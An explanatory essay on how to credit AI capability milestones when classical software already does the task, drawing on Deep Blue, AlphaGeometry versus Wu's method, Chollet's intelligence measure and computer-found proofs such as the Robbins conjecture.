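# What counts as an AI capability milestone when classical software can already do the task

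## What can software do without learning, and why is the credit disputed?

A milestone in artificial intelligence (AI) is a stated task whose first achievement people take as a sign of progress. Disputes over credit start when older software could already do some of the task. In January 2024, *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (Trinh, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presented AlphaGeometry, a Google DeepMind system built around a neural network, which solved 25 of 30 olympiad geometry problems. Three months later, *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists* (Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024) described a system that solved 21 of the same 30 problems on a laptop without a neural network. It combined hand-written deduction rules with an algebraic method that the mathematician Wu Wen-Tsün published in 1978.

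The dispute stems from the difference between two ways of getting a computer to do something. In classical software, people write out the method. People create a learned model by writing a training procedure that adjusts a large set of numbers until the system's output fits the examples or earns a reward, without anyone writing out the resulting method. Neural networks, including the language models behind today's chatbots, are learned models.

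Software that learns and software that doesn't have both been called AI. John McCarthy coined the term in the 1950s, and in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* McCarthy (2007) listed search, inference and planning as branches of the field, along with learning from experience. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the term has never referred to a coherent set of technologies. As a description of how people use the term, that is hard to deny, since it covers both chess programs and text generators.

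### Search, solvers, provers, checkers and planners

To see how search works, suppose White has two possible moves, A and B, and Black has two replies to each. A scoring rule gives each of the four resulting positions a number, high when the position favours White.

| White plays | Black replies | Score for White |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | first reply | +1 |
| A | second reply | +2 |
| B | first reply | −5 |
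| B | second reply | +3 |

Move B could lead to White's best position in the table, but Black would choose the reply with the lowest score. That makes B worth −5 and A worth +1, so White should play A. This procedure, called minimax, works back from the final positions to the present one, taking the minimum score where the opponent chooses and the maximum where the player chooses. White's position is therefore worth max(min(1, 2), min(−5, 3)) = 1.

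Once a program has calculated that A is worth +1, it can abandon B as soon as it finds the −5, because Black's other reply cannot raise B's value above −5. Programmers call this shortcut alpha-beta pruning. A typical chess position has about 40 available moves, so looking twelve moves ahead (six by each side) means evaluating 40¹², or about 1.7 × 10¹⁹, final positions. If the program happens to examine the best moves first, pruning cuts that to roughly 2 × 40⁶, or about 8 billion.

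Chess games are too long for any program to search every line of play to the end, so the program stops partway and uses an evaluation function to estimate which side is better off. This function is a formula that adds up points for pieces, king safety and other factors. Korf's 1997 workshop paper, *Does Deep-Blue use AI?*, traces minimax to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's 1944 book on game theory, and dates both the evaluation function and alpha-beta pruning to the 1950s.

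Other classical programs search for different things. A solver takes a problem in a formal language and looks for values that satisfy it. Given the three conditions "A or B", "not A, or C" and "not B, or not C", a SAT (satisfiability) solver might return A true, B false, C true. If no combination worked, it would report that. A planner takes a starting state, a goal and a list of actions with their effects, and returns a sequence of actions, such as fetching the key, unlocking the door and walking through.

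*Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions* (Duan, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes how an automated theorem prover looks for a proof in geometry. The prover has a fixed set of rules of the form "if these facts hold, so does this one", and applies them by brute force to everything known about the figure. If the desired conclusion is among the facts it deduces, the chain of rules leading to that conclusion is the proof. If not, something has to add a new point to the figure and run the prover again.

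A proof checker verifies each step of a finished proof but does not find proofs. *John McCarthy*, Meyer's 2011 obituary, reprints a 1962 passage in which McCarthy asked for such programs. He wanted programmers to prove that their programs meet their specifications, and a computer to check the proofs. Lean is the checker that matters most in recent AI news. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's language model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem about prime numbers, and released the proof as Lean code. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that two organisations, one of them responsible for Lean, confirmed the result within a day. Lean's part was to verify the proof that Alpöge and Claude had found.

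### Systems that mix the two

Many well-known systems are partly classical and partly learned. In AlphaGeometry, a neural network suggests points to add and a hand-written engine makes the deductions. DeepMind's AlphaProof is a learned prover that works inside Lean, a proof checker. DeepMind entered AlphaProof and a second version of AlphaGeometry for the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, and the pair finished one point short of a gold medal. Experts had first translated the five non-geometry problems into Lean by hand, according to *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*. A year later, Google's Gemini Deep Think and an experimental OpenAI model both reached gold level working in ordinary language throughout, according to *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026). The 2024 result relied on a checker and a deduction engine in a way that the later results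 did not, a difference that a headline about "AI at the Olympiad" would leave out.

Language models can also use classical software through a scaffold, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a way to act. For example, a model that is bad at finding satisfying assignments for long logic formulas may still be able to write the formula in a solver's input language. The scaffold then runs the solver and passes back a correct answer. The model and solver can do the task together, but it is arguable whether the model itself can do it.

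### Deep Blue

The best-documented argument about credit concerns a machine with very little learning in it. In May 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the reigning world chess champion, by 3.5 to 2.5 over six games. Its builders, Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001), in *Deep Blue*, describe an alpha-beta search spread over 480 purpose-built chips, which examined an average of 126 million positions a second during the longer searches of the match. In three minutes the machine looked about twelve moves ahead along every line, counting both sides' moves, and it went deeper where one side's replies were forced. (Three minutes at that speed comes to about 23 billion positions, so the depth is roughly what the arithmetic above would lead one to expect.)

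Deep Blue's evaluation function recognised about 8,000 patterns, and people designed and tuned most of them. One table scored rooks by whether an enemy pawn stood on the same file, what protected that pawn and how central the file was. A special rule gave a rook about half the value of an open file when the pawn in its way could capture something. The team considered that rule critical in the second game, which Deep Blue won. Grandmasters also compiled an opening book of about 4,000 positions by hand.

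Deep Blue did use data in a few places. One automatic tool analysed the weights for pawns sheltering the king and showed that the hand-set values were too low, so the team raised them before the match. Another identified features whose weights did not stabilise, and the engineers then reworked those features themselves. A statistical summary of 700,000 grandmaster games influenced the machine's choice of moves when the opening book ran out. Classical software is still the right label, because these were small additions to a method that people wrote, although someone could cite them to argue that Deep Blue was a learning system.

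Critics said Deep Blue had won its 1997 match against Kasparov by brute force, examining an enormous number of positions without understanding any of them. IBM's company history page, *Deep Blue*, now also uses the phrase "brute force computing power." The engineering record only partly supports this. In slides for the chip conference Hot Chips, the designers called chip speed secondary and aimed to encode every evaluation term they could find in chess books. After Kasparov beat an earlier version 4–2 in 1996, the team judged the search good enough and spent the great majority of its time on the evaluation function. But it also more than doubled the number of chips, so the 1997 score doesn't show how much of the win came from chess knowledge and how much from speed.

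In *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, an essay from the week of the victory, McDermott (1997) disputed the complaint itself, arguing that any explanation of intelligence would consist of small steps that are not themselves intelligent, just as no single neuron is. If a grandmaster finds a move by comparing the board with 10,000 remembered positions, onlookers call it insight because the grandmaster is unaware of the comparisons, but they would call it blind if a computer did the same thing and printed a log.

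McDermott nonetheless rated Deep Blue only "a little bit" intelligent, because it was narrow. It could not recognise a chess piece on a table or talk about the game it had just won. This looks like the stronger of the two objections, because one can test a system for breadth, whereas almost any program will look like mere mechanism to someone who has seen how it works.

### The AI effect and the opposite error

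IBM's website for the Deep Blue match had a list of frequently asked questions, which included whether Deep Blue was AI, and the company answered no. Korf objected that if any technique deserves to be called AI, search with an evaluation function does, and he suspected IBM of avoiding a label with a bad reputation. IBM's current history says the same match heralded a future of "supercomputers and artificial intelligence". Deep Blue had been in a museum for most of the time between the two accounts, so the new description reflects a change in the term's reputation.

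The AI effect is this habit of no longer calling an achievement AI once people understand how it works. Several popular books credit McCarthy with its usual slogan, "As soon as it works, no one calls it AI any more". The attribution rests on Meyer, a former student, who wrote just after McCarthy's death in 2011 that he had heard him say it. O'Toole (2024), in *Quote*, a posting to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, found no earlier attribution to McCarthy. But the idea goes back at least to 1971, when Donald Michie credited Bertram Raphael with defining AI as a collective name for problems that nobody yet knows how to solve properly by computer.

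Some real cases support the slogan. Early AI researchers wrote programs to factor polynomials and integrate functions, and these worked so well that the subject moved out of AI and into the study of algorithms. Korf describes how this would happen even without any prejudice against machines. When a subfield succeeds, its members found their own conferences and journals and stop calling themselves AI researchers, so AI is left with the failures and the untried ideas.

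Deep Blue disappointed McCarthy, although the slogan might suggest he would have defended it. In *AI as Sport*, a review for *Science* a month after the match, McCarthy (1997) took up an old comparison between chess in AI and the fruit fly in genetics. He wrote that computer chess had developed as genetics might have if geneticists had spent their time since 1910 breeding flies to race: "mainly we would have very fast fruit flies". McCarthy (1989), in *Making Computer Chess More Scientific*, had already called for new kinds of competition that would do more for the science, so he was not changing his standard because Deep Blue had won.

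McCarthy complained that tournament programmers had given up two ideas when faster hardware made it possible to examine every move. Early chess programs discarded unpromising moves without examining them, and one Soviet program rejected moves by analogy with moves that had failed in a parallel position. He also noted that human players divide a board into regions, analyse each and then consider how they interact, which no chess program did. He asked readers to imagine chess on a board of 8 squares by 32. He thought people would play it almost as well as the ordinary game, while existing programs would not be able to search it deeply. He wanted tournaments with severe limits on computation, perhaps one second a move on a standard machine.

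None of this meant that Deep Blue was not AI. McCarthy held that programs which perform impressively using only well-understood mechanisms should count as "somewhat intelligent", but he was bothered by how little anyone had learned. If a computer needed vastly more computation than a person to do equally well, he took that as proof that its designers did not yet understand what the task requires. So a person can reject the AI effect and still think a particular success contributed little to science.

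The opposite error is to credit new AI with something that old software did long ago, such as treating a language model's ability to factor polynomials as a first for machines. A subtler version occurs when researchers set the baseline, the existing method they compare a new system against, too low. The new system then gets credit for results the existing method could already achieve. The original AlphaGeometry results listed Wu's method as solving ten of the 30 problems, but Sinha and colleagues ran it through different software and solved fifteen.

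### Three questions that get confused

Much of the dispute over Deep Blue came from treating three questions as one: whether a machine can do the task, whether a new kind of system can do it, and what success predicts about other tasks.

Deep Blue showed that a machine could beat the world chess champion under tournament conditions, and the amount of hardware it used does not make that result less real. Little about its method was new. The core technique was about forty years old, and the novelty lay in the chips, the refinements to the search and the amount of hand-made chess knowledge. The win was also a weak predictor of progress in other games. Go was the obvious next test, and ten years after the match McCarthy still described Go programs as very bad players. A Go position can offer up to 361 moves, which makes it impractical to search every line of play.

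A language model that plays passable chess adds nothing to what machines can do, since Deep Blue would easily beat it. Its play may still be informative, because nobody built the model for chess, and so it is evidence about what else such training might produce. Bender would resist that inference, on the grounds that the systems people group under AI are all separate and purpose-built, and that the shared name creates an illusion of one flexible thing. That is true of a chess machine and a protein-folding program, but it is much harder to defend for a single language model that translates, writes code and proves theorems.

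With the Riemann hypothesis, the argument is now almost entirely about what AI will do next. Landymore reports that the proof runs to millions of lines that mathematicians cannot read, and that many of them doubt the use of a proof that teaches nobody anything. This complaint recalls 1997, and McCarthy would have recognised it, but it concerns what people gain from the result, and the theorem is still proved. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the AI-risk researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who drew a much larger conclusion. He conceded that earlier successes left room to ask whether AI was solving famous problems that happened to be easy for it. But this was the problem people had most often named in advance as a warning sign, and he expects the methods behind the proof to carry over to anything one can definitely test, including the work of improving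 AI. The condition about testing matters because Lean gives mathematics a nearly perfect test, so success there is much weaker evidence about work that nobody knows how to grade.

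## What rules have been proposed for counting a milestone?

People who argue about whether a feat is an AI milestone usually rely on one of four rules, though they seldom say which. Under the result rule, a task counts once any machine does it. Under the method rule, it counts only when a learned model does it. The generality rule requires a system that wasn't built for that task, and the added-value rule requires an improvement on the best existing software. These names aren't standard, and few writers hold any of the rules strictly. Each rule has a good argument for it but is hard to accept in at least one case.

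### Judging by results

The result rule is attractive because people can measure what a machine does, whereas they may never agree on whether it thinks. Marvin Minsky, one of the field's founders, defined AI in 1968 as the science of getting machines to do things that would require intelligence if people did them. McDermott argued similarly in 1997 that denying Deep Blue thinks about chess is like denying an airplane flies because it doesn't flap its wings. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, François Chollet (2019) blames Minsky's way of thinking for a long run of systems that perform such tasks without being intelligent.

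Time's *How Hard Is Chess*, an essay on Deep Blue, takes the opposite side. It argues that Deep Blue plays chess because people designed it to, just as a calculator adds, and that it doesn't want to win or mind losing. A defender of the result rule can accept all of that, because under that rule the milestone depends on whether a machine has beaten the world champion, not on whether the machine has a mind.

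"Levels of AGI" (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) gives the most developed version of the rule. It describes artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system at least as capable as a human at most tasks, and its first principle is to define AGI by capabilities, not processes. It grades performance separately from generality, so a chess engine can be superb but narrow and a chatbot mediocre but general. Its percentiles compare a system with adults who have the relevant skill.

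| Level | Performance | Narrow examples | General examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0: No AI | none stated | calculator software, compilers | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do the work |
| 1: Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | SHRDLU and other simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | at least the 50th percentile | Siri, Watson | none yet |
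| 3: Expert | at least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | none yet |
| 4: Exceptional | at least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | none yet |
| 5: Superhuman | better than every human | AlphaFold, AlphaZero, Stockfish | none yet |

Above Level 0, how a system works does not affect its grade. Deep Blue, which used hand-made chess knowledge, gets the same grade as AlphaGo, a learned system. AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself, gets the same grade as Stockfish, an engine that began as classical search and later added a small neural network. SHRDLU, a 1971 program that took instructions in English about toy blocks, gets the lowest grade that still counts as AI.

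Morris and colleagues classify the calculator as "No AI" without giving a reason, although it multiplies better than any person alive and so meets their table's definition of superhuman at a narrow task. They do call their placings approximate, and most readers would expect a calculator to be left out. But neither its performance nor its narrowness can explain the exclusion, since Stockfish is also narrow and is counted as AI. The classification seems to rely on some judgement about process after all. This is the hardest case for the result rule, because anyone who applies the rule consistently has to count the calculator among the great AI milestones.

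In AI100's *Defining AI (Annotated)* (2021), a Stanford study panel holds that a calculator differs from a human brain in scale, speed, autonomy and generality, but not in kind. This view is at least consistent, although the panel adds that such simple devices bear little resemblance to today's AI.

In the general column, the grade depends on the level a system reaches across most cognitive tasks, including learning new skills. By this standard, the chatbots of September 2023 were rated Level 1 because they could write short essays and simple code at Level 2 but were worse at mathematics and at getting facts right. These grades are three years old and should not be used to judge current models. Morris and colleagues leave open which tasks belong on the list and what share of them a system must pass.

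Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, divide generality into levels. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), they objected to classifying systems as either narrow or general. The objection has some force for milestones, because a program that could learn any board game would be more general than a chess engine but less general than a chatbot, so it would fit neither category well.

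### Counting only systems that learn

Some people think AI has to learn, which rules out the calculator. In their introduction to a 2019 special issue of the *California Management Review*, the business professors Haenlein and Kaplan define AI as a system's ability to interpret data, learn from it and use what it has learned to reach goals through flexible adaptation. They class Deep Blue as an expert system, meaning a collection of if-then rules, and conclude that expert systems are "technically speaking not true AI". That label is odd because Deep Blue worked mainly by search, but their conclusion would hardly change without it, since Deep Blue learned very little.

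The best argument for the method rule is that when a learned model succeeds at a task, there is some reason to hope that similar training will work on other tasks for which nobody can write the rules. A hand-written program most likely succeeds because somebody understood that particular task. People can write down a way to play chess, but an expert system cannot easily learn to tell a muffin from a Chihuahua, to use Haenlein and Kaplan's example. In a 1958 passage that Chollet quotes, the researcher Friedberg wrote that to get a machine to translate or to do imaginative mathematics, people must either reduce the activity to an exact science or build a machine that can manage without precise instructions.

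Chollet also gives a counterexample to the method rule, a hash table with a locality-sensitive hash function. The table stores every past situation with the right response and handles a new situation by looking up the nearest match. It learns from data, and with enough recorded play it could master any video game. The method rule would therefore count the table as AI but not Deep Blue, which is hard to believe.

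Procaccia (2019), in *Beware of Geeks Bearing AI Gifts*, gives a different reason to resist the rule: machine learning is only one of about a dozen areas of AI. Another is heuristic search, whose best-known algorithm, A*, grew out of a 1960s project to get a robot called Shakey to move around obstacles. A* picks its next step by adding two numbers. It also solves puzzles, because getting from a puzzle's starting arrangement to its solution is much like getting from one place to another. Excluding A* from AI would exclude a good part of the field's history.

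A softer version of the method rule would allow systems that use search to count. Bender reports three criteria from the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor, one of which is whether developers specified a system's behaviour directly in code or whether it emerged indirectly, for instance through learning or searching a database. Deep Blue might pass, since nobody at IBM wrote down the moves it would play against Kasparov. But nobody writes down the answers a calculator will display either, so whether a system passes depends largely on what "directly" means.

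### Chollet and the generality rule

Chollet argues that skill at a task is equally poor evidence of intelligence whether it comes from hand-written knowledge or from training data, because developers who know the task in advance can use either one to produce that skill. Deep Blue relied on knowledge that people built in, which he calls priors, while the hashtable relies on experience. A high score from either system does not show that it could cope with something its makers had not prepared it for.

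OpenAI Five is his clearest example of skill gained through extensive training. The system learned to beat top human players at the video game Dota 2 by training on the equivalent of 45,000 years of play. Within days of its public release, non-champion players found ways to beat it reliably. It could also play only a restricted version with 16 of the game's more than 100 characters.

Chollet uses the same idea to answer people who regard the AI effect as goalpost-moving. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have used a general ability to learn, and can reasonably be expected to learn other things. This inference fails for a program that reached the same strength in another way. On this view, the intelligence behind Deep Blue belonged to its engineers, who could have worked on other problems, and the program was only the product of their thinking.

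He therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill over a range of tasks, taking into account its priors, its experience and how much the tasks demand that it generalise. In outline, each task contributes:

skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

Chollet measures everything except skill using algorithmic complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output. Priors are the share of information in the shortest program that does the task well enough that the system already holds before training. Experience is the relevant new information the system receives in training, added up step by step on the same scale. If a slow learner needs a hundred steps to absorb what a fast learner absorbs in ten, Chollet counts all hundred steps for the slow learner and only ten for the fast one. Generalisation difficulty is the share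 of the shortest adequate program that is still missing, given the system's starting state and the simplest program that performs best in training.

Suppose three systems end up equally skilled at one task. The figures here are invented.

| System | Generalisation difficulty | Priors | Experience | Difficulty ÷ (priors + experience) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hand-coded program | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
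| Slow learner | 0.6 | 0.1 | 2.9 | 0.2 |
| Fast learner | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.6 |

The fast learner and the hand-coded program would score the same on a test of skill, but the fast learner scores twelve times as high on Chollet's measure. The full formula also weights each task by how much people value it and averages over all the tasks being considered, so performance on one task isn't enough to determine how intelligent a system is.

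Nobody can calculate the formula exactly, because no general method exists for finding the shortest program. Chollet offers it as a guide to designing tests. In practice, he mainly asks that neither the system nor its developers have seen the test tasks beforehand. He tried to meet this requirement with a set of grid puzzles called ARC. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a descendant of ARC that measures efficiency by counting actions in an unfamiliar environment.

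A sorting algorithm that has been proved correct does not generalise at all in Chollet's sense, because the proof already covers every list of numbers. An image classifier that recognises cats in new photographs generalises locally, and a robot that could make coffee in a stranger's kitchen would generalise broadly. Chollet wrote in 2019 that only people, and perhaps some other animals, could handle entirely new kinds of task.

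He also wrote that the deep learning models of the time were conceptually similar to the hashtable. That comparison is no longer plausible for a language model that can prove new theorems. But he had allowed that methods derived from deep learning might do better, and under his theory it is still fair to ask how much of such a model's skill comes from an enormous quantity of training data.

*On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts Chollet's view that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that it is the whole of it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that definitions based on performance may be so loose that existing systems pass trivially, while Chollet's may be so narrow that the test measures aptitude for one class of puzzle. The second problem seems specific to ARC, and a better set of unseen tasks would solve it.

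AlphaFold is a harder case for the generality rule because it predicts the shapes of proteins better than the world's top scientists but does nothing else. If only general systems count, AlphaFold was not a milestone, which most biologists would find bizarre. Chollet can avoid this conclusion without abandoning his theory, because he accepts that performance is the right measure when the task itself is the goal, as it is for someone who wants protein structures. But this exception means his theory can't serve as a rule for every milestone.

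### Counting only the improvement

The added-value rule counts what a new system can do that existing software can't, which is mostly what someone deciding whether to adopt the system wants to know. Hardly anyone proposes this rule as a definition of AI, but people apply it whenever they insist on a fair baseline. Morris and colleagues apply it to self-driving cars. They say that comparing such a car with a person driving without any modern safety aids would not be very informative for judging whether the car is safe enough, because the realistic alternative includes some of those aids.

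The rule guards against giving a new system credit for an old ability, but it also means that a system's credit can change when the system itself does not. AlphaGeometry's lead over Wu's method shrank by a third when Sinha and colleagues reran the older method. On tasks for which nobody has tried to write good software, even a modest program would count as a milestone.

The rule is hardest to defend for a single model that matches the best specialised program on each of a thousand tasks but beats none of them. Judged task by task, the model adds nothing, yet one system that could replace a thousand programs would obviously be news. A defender of the rule could sensibly reply that the fair baseline is the best existing system of similar breadth, but then the model would count as a milestone largely because of its generality.

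### Is "AI" the right word?

All four rules assume that "AI" names something whose progress one can follow, and Bender denies this. She argues that the term was marketing from the start. McCarthy and his co-authors needed a wrapper for the funding proposal behind the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which ranged from programming languages to artificial neurons, and they wanted to keep their distance from the neighbouring field of cybernetics. The name now covers protein-structure predictors, chess programs, transcription software, recommendation systems and chatbots. Defining it by likeness to people doesn't help much, in her view, because it is unclear whether a system must do something that only people could do before or anything that people can do. (The result rule and the generality rule differ in roughly this way.)

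Bender also distinguishes three meanings of "generalisation": a system works on data that its developers held back; developers can train one kind of algorithm for many different tasks, although each trained system remains a specialist; or a system learns as flexibly as a person does. She complains that researchers treat a very large dataset, or a test with many parts, as evidence of human-like generality. Chollet makes nearly the same complaint about tests that bundle many tasks together, since developers can still prepare for each task. He wants better tests of flexible learning, whereas Bender regards the pursuit of such learning as a source of bad science and social harm.

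Procaccia concedes that the term "AI" is broad, vague and "a bit of a misnomer", but thinks it is justified. Search, planning and machine learning share a vocabulary, which helps good ideas spread from one area to another. This is a decent defence of AI as the name of a research field, but it doesn't help anyone decide whether a particular result is a milestone.

A better reply to Bender is that people know what to test in something labeled a "chess program", whereas a general-purpose language model has no such label. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a successor to the "Levels" paper, argues that without agreed measurements, researchers struggle to communicate progress and policymakers to write effective rules. Such measurements need some name for what is being measured.

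People can agree on a word and still disagree about its meaning. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) collects rival definitions of AGI. One requires resourcefulness and reliability comparable to a human's, while another requires a system to outdo the smartest humans at every cognitive skill. A system could easily meet one definition and fail the other. Bender advises giving a working definition for the purpose at hand, which people can do even if they reject the rest of her argument.

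### One task, four dates

An invented history of one task, multiplying any two ten-digit numbers, shows how far the rules conflict. Chollet says human minds are badly suited to this sort of task.

In year 1 an engineer writes a program that multiplies by the schoolbook method and never makes a mistake. In year 5 researchers train a neural network only on a billion worked multiplications, and it gets 99% of new ones right. In year 10 a language model that has not been trained on multiplication reads a page about the method, practises on five examples and gets 95% right. In year 12 a programmer finds a shortcut that gives exact answers in half the time.

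Under the result rule, the milestone falls in year 1 and no later system counts. The method rule puts it in year 5, and the generality rule puts it in year 10. Under the added-value rule there are two milestones, one in year 1, when there was no earlier software to beat, and one in year 12. The network and the language model don't count under that rule, because both are less accurate than a program people already had.

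These dates don't contradict one another. Year 1 is when machines became able to do the task, year 5 is when training alone could produce the skill, and year 10 is when a system could learn it without preparation. Year 12 is when people who need to multiply numbers should switch software.

A believer in the method rule would expect the network's success to carry over to other tasks, while Chollet would expect little carry-over because the network was trained on a billion examples. A network could memorise all 8,100 pairs of two-digit numbers. But there are 81 quintillion pairs of ten-digit numbers, and a billion examples would cover only about one in 81 billion, so the network must have learned something better than a list of answers. Researchers could test how much this helps with another task by training the network on division and counting the examples it needs.

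Morris and colleagues disagree with Chollet about what intelligence means, and no experiment would settle the disagreement. Morris and colleagues would call a system AGI if it did most cognitive tasks as well as a skilled adult, including learning new ones, however much data its makers had used, whereas Chollet's measure of intelligence takes the amount of data into account.

The four dates also conflict whenever people need a single one. Two people who bet on the year in which "AI can multiply ten-digit numbers" might find in year 5 that one thinks the bet ended four years ago and the other thinks it is still open. To avoid this, they would have needed to specify in advance what kind of system counts, how much its makers may prepare it, and whether it has to beat existing software.

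## What did learned models add to automated theorem proving?

Computers settled open problems in mathematics well before learned models could prove anything interesting. Two cases, from 1996 and 2016, show what search alone could do and how much human preparation it needed.

### The Robbins conjecture

In 1933 the mathematician E. V. Huntington gave three equations from which one can derive the whole of Boolean algebra, the algebra of "and", "or" and "not". Under the first two, the order and grouping of terms joined by "or" make no difference. Herbert Robbins soon conjectured that a simpler equation could replace the third. With + for "or" and n for "not", it is:

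n(n(x + y) + n(x + n(y))) = x

Ordinary logic obeys this equation. The first inner term means "neither x nor y" and the second means "y but not x". Together they cover every case in which x is false, so negating the whole gives back x. The hard question was whether anything that obeys Robbins's equation and the two simple ones must also obey all the laws of Boolean algebra. Robbins and Huntington could not find a proof, and Alfred Tarski and his students later studied the problem.

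*Robbins Algebras Are Boolean* (McCune, 1996) describes how EQP, an automated theorem prover from Argonne National Laboratory, found a proof on 10 October 1996 that every Robbins algebra is Boolean. Human work had already reduced what EQP needed to prove. In the early 1980s, S. Winker proved by hand, with hints from earlier prover searches, that a Robbins algebra is Boolean if it meets one very weak condition, namely that it contains two elements C and D for which n(C + D) = n(C). EQP assumed that no such pair existed, then kept substituting equals for equals until it reached a contradiction. The successful search took about eight days on one processor.

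McCune also steered the program. *Introductory Comment to Pages concerning the Solution of Robbins Problem* (Marciszewski, 1997) quotes his remark that it was not "a simple matter of giving the conjecture and pushing a button". He ran EQP many times, watching the output and adjusting the search settings between runs. But he did not know the proof. EQP found one in several of the searches, after people had failed to find one for sixty years.

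### Colouring the whole numbers

A Pythagorean triple is three whole numbers with a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5. Ronald Graham offered $100 for an answer to whether every whole number can be coloured red or blue so that no triple is all one colour. In *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer*, Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016) proved that such a colouring exists for the numbers up to 7,824 but not for the numbers up to 7,825.

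"Solving and Verifying the Boolean Pythagorean Triples Problem via Cube-and-Conquer" used SAT solvers to test whether the numbers from 1 to n can be coloured red or blue so that no Pythagorean triple, such as 3, 4 and 5, is all one colour. Each number gets a variable, true for red and false for blue, and each triple gets two conditions, that at least one of its numbers is red and that at least one is blue. A 19-line program writes out all the conditions. For the numbers up to 7,824, a solver found a colouring, which anyone can check in a second. For the numbers up to 7,825, it had to rule out all 2⁷⁸²⁵ colourings, a number with 2,356 digits.

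Nobody can check the colourings one at a time. The team first dropped numbers that could not cause a conflict, which left 3,745. They fixed the colour of 2,520, since swapping red and blue throughout doesn't affect whether a colouring works. One solver then split the problem into a million cases by fixing the colours of at most a few dozen numbers in each, and another solver showed that each case was impossible. Hand-tuning the rules for choosing each split reduced the estimated computing time from 300,000 processor-hours to 35,000, or about two days on 800 processor cores.

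The resulting proof fills almost 200 terabytes, and Heule and colleagues describe such proofs as "a giant heap of random information" from a human point of view. The colouring breaks down at 7,825. In every valid colouring up to 7,824, the numbers 5,180 and 5,865 share one colour, while 625 and 7,800 share the other. Each pair forms a triple with 7,825, so 7,825 can take neither colour. But only the search showed that those four numbers must have those colours, and the team left open whether a readable proof exists.

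Later that year, *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016) described a checker, itself proved correct, that checked a reconstructed version of the whole proof in about 2,600 days of processor time. That leaves only the translation into logic to trust, which is 19 lines of code that a person can read.

In both cases, people had found a form of the problem that required only search. EQP had one equation and a modest target, while the SAT solvers had a finite list of cases. Many theorems do not come in such a form, because the proof needs an object that is not in the problem statement.

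### How AlphaGeometry works

School geometry is full of such theorems. Trinh and colleagues designed AlphaGeometry to supply the missing object, usually an extra point. When its hand-written deduction engine gets stuck, a small language model takes the problem and any points already added, and writes one more construction, such as "construct point X so that ABCX is a parallelogram". The engine then runs again with the new point, and the two alternate until the engine reaches the conclusion or the program hits its limit of 16 rounds. Because any single suggestion may be useless, the program explores up to 512 sequences of suggestions in parallel.

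Take a triangle ABC in which AB = AC, and suppose the task is to prove that the angles at B and C are equal. The engine starts with one equality of lengths and gets stuck. The language model proposes D, the midpoint of BC. Now the engine has BD = DC, and the two smaller triangles ABD and ACD also share the side AD. All three pairs of sides match, so the triangles are congruent and the angle at B equals the angle at C. (There is a proof without D, which compares the triangle with its own mirror image, but the engine did not find it.)

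Besides applying geometric rules, the engine writes equalities between angles, lengths or ratios as linear equations and combines them by Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving such equations. This lets it follow long chains of angle equalities that the rules alone would miss.

The language model's training also depended on the engine. Trinh and colleagues generated nearly a billion random figures and used the engine to deduce facts about them. For each fact, they traced back the steps that led to it and looked for points that the proof used but the statement did not need. Those points became examples of useful constructions, which taught the model a skill that the engine lacked. The process produced 100 million distinct theorems with proofs, none of which came from a person, and about 9 million of the proofs used an extra point.

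The team tested the system on 30 problems from past International Mathematical Olympiads, which people had translated into a special geometric language. The team left out about a quarter of the Olympiad's geometry problems because the language could not express them.

| System | Problems solved out of 30 |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-4 alone | 0 |
| Older rule-based engine | 7 |
| Wu's method, as first reported | 10 |
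| AlphaGeometry's engine alone | 14 |
| Engine with GPT-4 proposing points | 15 |
| Engine with hand-written rules for adding points | 18 |
| AlphaGeometry | 25 |

Adding the trained model let the engine solve eleven more problems than it could alone, which is a large effect. The model added seven problems when compared with hand-written rules for adding points that used a similar amount of computing. The engine also gained seven when people added algebra to it. The two comparisons involving the trained model isolate the effect of learning, and they are less dramatic than the one in the paper's summary, where AlphaGeometry solved 25 problems and Wu's method solved ten.

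### Wu's method and the dispute over the baseline

Wu's method turns geometry into algebra, and the isosceles triangle shows how. Put B at (0, 0), C at (c, 0) and A at (x, y). The hypothesis AB = AC means that x² + y² = (x − c)² + y², which simplifies to:

h = c(2x − c) = 0

The angles at B and C have tangents y/x and y/(c − x). They are equal when:

g = y(c − 2x) = 0

Multiplying g by c gives c·g = −y·h. If h is zero, then c·g is zero, so g must be zero unless c is. The theorem therefore holds whenever B and C are different points (c ≠ 0). The method needed no extra point, and it produced a condition that the usual statement of the theorem leaves implicit.

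An Olympiad geometry problem has many coordinates. Wu's method rearranges the hypotheses so that each equation introduces one new coordinate, then divides the conclusion by each equation in turn, removing one coordinate at a time. A final remainder of zero proves the theorem. In principle the method can decide every problem in the set of 30, but the polynomials can grow so large that the computer runs out of memory.

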